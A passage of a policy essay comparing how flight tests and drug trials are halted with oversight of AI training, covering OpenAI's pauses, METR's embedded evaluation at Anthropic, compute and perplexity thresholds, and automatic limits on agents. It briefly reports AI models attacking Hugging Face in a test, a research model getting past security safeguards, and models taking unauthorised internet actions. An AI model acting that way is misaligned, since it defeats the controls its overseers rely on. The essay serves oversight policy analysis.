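| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Yes | Partly, through limits on growth and inputs and possibly emergency orders |
| Sanders bill | Unveiled in September; not enacted | New federal department | New federal department | Superintelligence only | Superintelligence only, by a permanent ban |
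| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic, by agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No instrument in force gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a training run. The SAFE draft and the Sanders bill would go some way towards doing so, but neither is law. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The White House may still resist a new regulator. Its proposed framework favours promoting innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

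### OpenAI's two pauses

Because no outside body can order a halt, the developer decides. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in late summer 2026. It explained the first pause that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company cited a July incident in which its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy.

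OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Some of that work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources into safety.

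The second pause came in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a 20 September incident in which an internal research model got past OpenAI's security safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar".

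These pauses are evidence that a company can stop itself. OpenAI had a written threshold, took early evidence about it seriously and interrupted valuable work while, as 刘 notes, its revenue growth was disappointing investors. In this respect it behaved like a drug company whose safety committee declines to approve the next dose.

The restart was less like a drug trial, because a sponsor has to satisfy the FDA before continuing after a clinical hold, while OpenAI only had to satisfy itself. 刘 reports that commenters on the August announcement asked what evidence anyone outside the company would see that the safeguards were ready. Some suspected that a safety pause could serve as cover for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference. The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI had resumed some of the work, which is a good reason to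 want a second opinion before a restart, although an independent reviewer might have made the same decision in August.

### METR's work at Anthropic

The best evidence of what an outsider can achieve without the power to order a halt comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It began with limited access. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

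Later that year METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The evaluation was unpaid and based largely on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

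In October Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access much like that of its employees. It was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They received company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but could still require redactions of certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

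METR published its most important findings on 5 November. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. Their rough guess was that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

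The public cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it said it wanted to remove details that might help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk under study. METR was able to list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss, but readers must still take METR's word, instead of Anthropic's, for much of the case behind its conclusions.

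METR also criticized the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

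METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Cotra read the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had apparently already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

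Anthropic declared that threshold met on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing. It said it based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration came five days after METR's report, which may well have influenced it. But Anthropic had been collecting its own data on the question for months, and its stated grounds did not require accepting METR's view of the July models. Only the company could make the declaration and decide how to respond, and it chose to delay its next pretraining run later that month.

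An evaluator that cannot order a halt can still achieve a good deal. METR found that the private version of a public report was less reassuring, and told the public about the difference. An evaluator could also give evidence to an authority that does have the power to halt. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would at least give elected officials the evidence that was redacted. But even if METR had found the risk unacceptable, it could not have prevented a training run. It could only have tried to persuade Anthropic or warn everyone else.

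### The comparison with bank supervisors

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The evaluators would report incidents, check that companies keep their safety commitments, and help assess both finished models and how they are trained. He cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

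The METR team at Anthropic has access comparable to a bank supervisor's, but it is there by agreement and has none of a supervisor's powers. US bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, can remove its executives and, in extreme cases, can have it closed, so a bank has to take its supervisor's questions seriously.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects AI companies to capture their monitors, partly through pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the companies paid the evaluators competitive salaries instead,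 the evaluators would depend on the firms they were judging. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen's with Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited while also earning large consulting fees from it. Andersen failed to stop the accounting fraud that led to Enron's collapse in 2001.

The Enron comparison does not fit METR very well, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It fits the White House Accord better, since the companies will hire their own auditors. But an evaluator can depend on a company that does not pay it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research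 centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some METR staff from reviewing Anthropic. METR criticised the August report, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have softened its judgements.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but that was only part of the proposal. The September essay also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. A binding speed limit would give someone outside the company some control over training.

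But Amodei does not want a general power to halt. The September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the November one calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. It adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and Karpf objects to this arrangement.

### Whether internal authority is enough

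The developer's own people, such as test pilots and drug companies' safety committees, call most halts in flight tests and drug trials, so it is too simple to say that those fields have external stop authority while AI has only internal authority. Halts in flight have to come from insiders, since an official in another city could not react to a sudden vibration in time. AI companies would also need their own staff to handle most halts, especially during internal tests in which a model can act within minutes.

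An outside authority can also set limits that insiders may tighten but not relax, as the Navy's airworthiness authority did for the V-22. It can take the decision to restart away from people who are keen to continue, and it can make concealing problems riskier. US rules require a drug trial's sponsor to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. A doctor who wants to stop a trial can cite those rules when a manager objects, whereas an engineer who wants to stop a training run at an AI company may have only the company's own policy to cite.

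Flight testing and drug trials cannot show whether internal authority to order a halt works only when an outside authority backs it, because both fields have had the two together for decades. They do show that outside authority is not sufficient to prevent harm. The UK's medicines regulator had approved the TGN1412 trial before six volunteers became critically ill.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing extended an automatic flight-control system to operate at lower speeds, and two of its pilots misled officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the change. The system played a central part in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to withhold approval, but it relied on Boeing for much of its information. An AI regulator would have the same problem unless its inspectors could see the evidence for themselves, so the four powers work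 best together.

OpenAI's pauses show that internal authority can work without outside backing, at least for a while and when the danger is obvious. It is harder to exercise when the evidence is ambiguous and stopping would be very expensive. Anthropic's August report, with its more cautious private estimate, suggests how a company may treat such evidence when no outsider can insist on a different interpretation.

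### Whether regulators could do the job

One objection to external stop authority is that governments lack the expertise to use it. They would have to compete for staff with companies that, judging by Karpf's figures, pay far more. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that an evaluator's expertise and the repeatability of its tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

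Governments already have some expertise. According to 刘, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. METR reached conclusions of national importance with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, though a regulator of the whole industry would need far more people.

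The FDA also does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous to order a hold, because missing information about the risks is sufficient grounds. A similar rule for AI would demand less of the regulator by putting much of the work on developers, who have the experts. The regulator would still need enough skill to recognise a poor answer, but METR's criticism of the February report shows that a small outside group can do that.

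The other common objection is that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. Karpf suspects this of Amodei's plan, which would require the rest of the industry to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Amodei's first essay lends this some support by promising that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone had to slow down together, the current leaders would probably stay in front.

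A stop power that applied only to the largest training runs would fall mainly on incumbents and leave out most start-ups and universities. SB 53 already reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Paperwork is more likely to give incumbents an unfair advantage, particularly if each state has different requirements. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. That argument concerns which government should hold the power, and it would apply equally to a federal law with a strong power to halt.

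### How the FDA gained the power to stop trials

The FDA did not always have this power over drug trials. Under the 1938 law, a company needed the agency's clearance to sell a new drug, but not to test one on people. From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide for sale in the United States, asking for better evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile, Richardson-Merrell, the company that wanted to sell it, still distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. The doctors gave it to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

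Kelsey could block release but could not stop the testing. Most proposals for AI would leave a regulator in a similar position.

Congress changed the law in 1962, and new FDA rules the following year required companies to submit animal data and a plan before testing a drug on people. The agency set out the modern procedure for clinical holds in 1987, and Congress wrote holds into the statute in 1997. Drug companies became easier to stop because Congress gave the FDA the authority and the FDA spent decades working out how to use it, not because of anything in the chemistry of their products.

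People could therefore fix AI's failure to meet the first condition. The analogy with drug trials still holds provided that governments act, and the thalidomide case gives them a reason to extend their authority to training as well as release. They may have much less time than the FDA had. Most measures in the SAFE draft would start 18 months after it became law. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's models would make about as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in three years at the earlier rate.

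## Whether AI training has steps between which to stop

A hold point comes between two steps. The continuity objection to the analogy is that AI development has no steps, and so no natural gap in which to hold a review. A model's abilities grow throughout pretraining and in every round of post-training. Even a finished model becomes more capable when someone gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem. Its developer may then use it in the research that produces the next model.

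The objection is strongest for the use of models in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. AI agents there could already run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. This work goes on every day and has no obvious stopping point.

Pretraining is different because each run has a definite start, so Anthropic could delay one in November. Developers also produce models one at a time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Each of the three was a separate step, but a regulator that reviewed only public releases would have missed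 them all.

### Steps in the older fields are chosen too

Airspeed and dose are also continuous. The X-59 flew through every speed between 230 and 260 mph. The team chose 260 as the next step, though no physical boundary required it, and decided to look at the data before flying that fast. Continuity alone therefore does not defeat the argument for halting AI development in the same way.

Chosen steps are useful in flight tests and drug trials partly because testers can measure how much more demanding the next step is. At a given altitude, the pressure of the air on an aircraft rises with the square of its speed, so going from 230 to 260 mph adds about 28 per cent. Testers also know roughly how long to wait for effects. A vibration usually shows within seconds. In drug trials, researchers can use the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, to estimate when most of a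 dose has gone. After five half-lives, about 97 per cent has gone. Some harms appear later, but the half-life gives researchers a starting point for deciding how long to wait.

### Effective compute as a ruler

The best-known measure for AI is effective compute, training computation adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses it. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ with the old one.

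In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to run new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from post-training and better tools. This was much like a dose-escalation plan, except that the fourfold step stayed the same size however close a model came to a dangerous ability. Cancer trials often shrink their increments as the dose rises, from doubling it at first to raising it by about a third later. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold figure but extended the three-month interval to six. In February 2026 the company replaced the rule with risk reports covering all its models, published every three to six months.

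Reports at fixed intervals work as hold points only if not much happens between them. How much happens depends largely on how fast training methods improve, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to estimate. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale, using the equation

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then related capability to the number of operations used in training, *F*:

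*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation, and *b* rises as methods improve. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is close to 6, each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability.

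If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a fourfold step takes ln 4 / ln *g* years. With hardware fixed and efficiency rising sixfold a year, that is about nine months. If developers also use four times as much raw computation each year, *g* is 24 and the step takes about five months. The benchmark scores also imply about five months, since a fourfold increase adds about 0.23 points of capability by the second equation and the best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year. At *g* = 24, effective compute grows roughly twofold in a three-month interval between risk reports and fivefold in a six-month interval.

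The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family supplies *k*, Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Improvements can also raise efficiency more in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. A developer that measures a new method only on small runs could therefore underestimate how big a step a large run will be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this error to be small if companies measure progress every few months, but is guessing that they do.

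Drug researchers also rely on a rough measure, and their tenfold safety factor allows for the imprecision. An AI developer could similarly plan for the fastest plausible progress. If efficiency rose fiftyfold a year and raw computation fourfold, effective compute would quadruple in about three months, so that would be the longest safe interval under a fourfold rule, and six months would be too long.

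### What efficiency does to compute thresholds

Laws mostly set their thresholds in raw operations, which are easier to define and check than effective compute. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

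Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its Claude models in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs weakens any rule that relies on that threshold alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that such a rule would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figures already include post-training. One reply to that post notes that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

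A fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company's training is unusually efficient. The tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

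David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that leading models use roughly 10²⁷. If that is true of some companies while most Claude models use less than a tenth as much, the same number of operations means different things in different laboratories. A revenue test like SB 53's would address much of Sacks's concern. A compute threshold can still be an easy way to decide whose work needs review, but it gives reviewers little idea of how much a new model differs from the last one.

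### Measuring the model instead

Another approach is to measure what training has produced. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Software divides the text into *N* fragments, called tokens, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is

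−(1/*N*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower number means better prediction. Engineers can calculate it for any checkpoint without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. This would create both a step and a hold point. Pachocki expects major new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

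OpenAI's data show why a measure of step size would be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the figures for 13 of the company's models, measured on its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A review schedule that suited 2024 would have allowed much larger steps between reviews in 2026.

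But the same measure barely changed during earlier years of rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar pretraining scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering.

Kaplan makes the same point with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

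A developer could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover share that concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but would still welcome a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme. Anthropic also divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token, so comparisons between companies need a correction. Davidmanheim reports that several people defending the proposal thought this correction would be easy.

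Benchmark indexes like Ho and colleagues' capture the effects of post-training, but their results depend on which tests they include. The research group Epoch AI, where most of that paper's team worked, found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But one of the four measures of progress it compared, based on a programming benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

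Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, shows how uneven a single step can be. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. An index averaging many skills could easily understate such a jump in one of them. A hold point based on the calendar would not have made the jump smaller, and reviewers could only have caught it by testing that dangerous skill directly before the model came into wide use.

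No single measurement is enough to judge a flight test either, so control rooms watch many at once. Kaplan similarly recommends tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers could agree on a set of measures like this now and improve it as they learn which ones give useful warnings.

### How long to wait

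AI has nothing like a drug's half-life. A model may become more capable weeks after its training ends, without any change to its weights, because someone discovers a better way to use it. Changes in the overall pace of progress take even longer to confirm. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually needed two to three months to detect a doubling of that pace, and when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

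In November Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. This bears directly on the continuity objection because it adds a pause to the use of each model to build the next, a process that seemed to have no gaps.

The two-week wait probably slows progress only a little. Even with effective compute growing 24-fold a year, it grows by about 13 per cent in two weeks, and most other research can continue. But nobody has shown that two weeks is long enough for serious problems to appear. The rule also covers only one use of the model, and staff could run into the same problems while using it for something else.

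Anthropic could improve on the figure by recording how long after the end of training it discovered each serious problem in past models. A 14-day wait would have some basis if most problems had appeared within ten days, but not if many had taken two months. The company could also begin internal use with a small, closely watched team, as a phase I trial gives the drug to one volunteer before the rest of the cohort. AI training therefore lacks a set waiting time largely because developers do not know how long problems take to appear, and they could narrow that gap with records they are well placed to keep.

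### Adding hold points to training

Testing a checkpoint creates a hold point only if the company pauses the run until it has the results. If the run continues during the tests, the model being tested is already out of date. During a pause, the company must leave the chips idle or give them other work.

Checkpoints also let a developer compare results with predictions, a method flight testers rely on heavily. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could write down its forecast for each checkpoint and stop if the result differed too much, as the V-22 team did with loads. This would catch surprises in the loss more reliably than surprises in particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

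Putting hold points only in pretraining could make matters worse. Kaplan expects companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Post-training therefore needs its own hold points, which can conveniently go between its rounds.

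Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly than effective compute does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model could help with a biological attack, in which evaluators have novices simulate the main stages and compare success rates with and without the model. A threshold also gives the developer a reason to stop that does not depend on the size of the last step.

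A threshold prevents harm only if the developer tests often enough to notice the model approaching it. A model like Mythos could go from well below a threshold to well above it in one step. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a warning level below the threshold, as the V-22 testers did. They also need to decide beforehand how to treat results near the threshold. Otherwise they may have disputes like the one between METR and Anthropic over whether AI was speeding up research by a factor of two or slightly less.

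A pause makes the next step harder to measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year during a six-month pause, the first run afterwards would get about 2.4 times as much effective compute from the same chips as before the pause. Reviewers should therefore compare the planned run with the last model they examined and count every improvement in method since then.

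Developers could therefore divide pretraining and post-training into separate steps, either by choice or because a law required it. These steps would be less reliable than those of a flight test, because the measurements are poor and nobody knows how long to wait before the next step. This weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it. The use of models for research is harder to divide. A company can delay introducing a new model, but once thousands of agents are at work, pausing them often for review would remove much of their value.

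### Halting without steps

Flight testing has a way to stop continuous activity. In late 2022 the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA put AI in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. According to The Air Current, the aircraft already had a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The programme progressed to a dogfight between an AI-flown and a human-flown aircraft in September 2023. Gray said every test had counted as low risk.

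The safety trips relied on limits for the aircraft, which engineers knew where to set from decades of flying F-16s, so no one had to understand the AI or measure its abilities. Developers could set similar limits on what an AI agent may do, such as which computers it can contact, how many copies of itself it can start, and how much computation it can use. Software outside the agent's control would cut off its access as it neared a limit, then alert a person. This kind of halt would not need a hold point, so it suits the daily use of models in research.

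Automatic limits on an AI agent have two weaknesses that those on the X-62A, a modified F-16, did not. An F-16's dangerous attitudes and speeds are well known, whereas an agent may cause harm through a series of actions that are each within the limits. A capable agent might also find a way around the software that enforces the limits, as OpenAI's research model did with its security safeguards in September. People would need to test the limits regularly by trying to defeat them, and add new ones after each failure.

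Drug regulators are also looking at faster ways to halt trials. In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot programme that would use AI in early-phase trials to improve safety monitoring, dose selection and early decisions about whether a trial should go ahead. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals replied. Several replies discussed real-time trials, in which the agency would follow results as they came in instead of waiting for a later submission. Sponsors would send the FDA safety and efficacy signals defined in advance, and the agency did not expect to need individual patients' data.

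For AI, the equivalent would be a continuous feed of agreed measurements from the developer to an outside evaluator or regulator. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three that could be included: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. With these and checkpoint results, an outsider could call for a halt between scheduled reviews, including during research that has no obvious steps.

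Faster data can be less reliable. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the FDA whether "real-time" meant raw records or data the sponsor had checked. Researchers at Duke University's health policy institute cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. AI developers would face the same choice between acting on a doubtful signal and waiting to confirm it. If false alarms are as common as in Ho and colleagues' simulations, a signal that progress has sped up should trigger a prompt review. Developers should reserve automatic stops for limits as clear as those on the X-62A.

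## Whether hazards show themselves before the next step

Reviewers at a hold point can stop a programme in time only if the hazard has already produced a change they can measure. Flight testers have such a warning sign for flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing within seconds.

### Flutter

The air pushing on an aircraft's wings and tail bends and twists them, which changes the air forces in turn. At low speeds, any vibration loses energy and dies away. Above a certain speed, each swing takes more energy from the air than the structure can absorb, and the vibration may grow until something breaks. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) notes that this has happened to home-built aircraft at only 55 mph.

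Engineers can often see flutter coming because damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, falls first. They express it as a percentage of the minimum damping that would prevent oscillation. At 6 per cent, each swing is about 31 per cent smaller than the one before; at 3 per cent, it is about 17 per cent smaller; and at zero, it is no smaller.

Suppose engineers measure damping of 6 per cent at 300 knots, 4.5 per cent at 350 and 3 per cent at 400. A straight line through these readings is

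*d* = 6 − 0.03(*v* − 300)

where *d* is damping in per cent and *v* is speed in knots. It reaches zero at 500 knots. The team would stop well short of that. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a traditional margin of 15 per cent, which here would put the limit at 425 knots.

The margin allows for errors in the line. If the third reading had been 2.5 per cent instead of 3, damping would have fallen by 1.5 points and then by 2. If it then fell by 2.5 points, it would reach zero at 450 knots. An error of half a point in one reading can therefore move the estimate by 50 knots, so engineers predict only as far as the next test point and then measure again.

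The warning also depends on shaking the aircraft hard enough. Von Schlippe, who ran the first formal flutter test in Germany in 1935, vibrated the structure at increasing airspeeds and watched for a sharp rise in its response. German engineers used the method successfully until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938. Kehoe says the probable causes were weak shaking equipment and poor instruments. In 1986, testers relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence to shake a Transavia aircraft and found no flutter, but its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight in rough weather.

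Flutter testing is still dangerous despite better equipment, because crews must fly close to the flutter speed to detect flutter, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which engineers predicted flutter from measurements at lower speeds, and another in which they could make no valid prediction. Even in this favourable example, engineers usually get warning of the hazard, but not always, and only if they know what to measure.

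### TGN1412

The researchers who tested TGN1412 had no such trend to follow. TeGenero, a German company, had designed the antibody to stimulate certain immune cells. It had passed the standard preclinical tests (Wilkinson, 2006, *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*). Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious harm.

Under the FDA method for setting a starting dose, the monkey dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram is divided by a conversion factor of about 3.1, giving a human equivalent of 16 milligrams per kilogram. A tenfold safety factor reduces that to 1.6. TeGenero started at 0.1, a sixteenth of what the method would have allowed and one five-hundredth of the monkey dose.

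On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital gave this dose to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart, and a placebo to two others. All six had a violent inflammatory reaction within about 90 minutes. They were in intensive care within hours, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007), and all six had multiple organ failure. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reports that the two men on placebo had no similar reaction, and the UK's medicines regulator suspended the trial.

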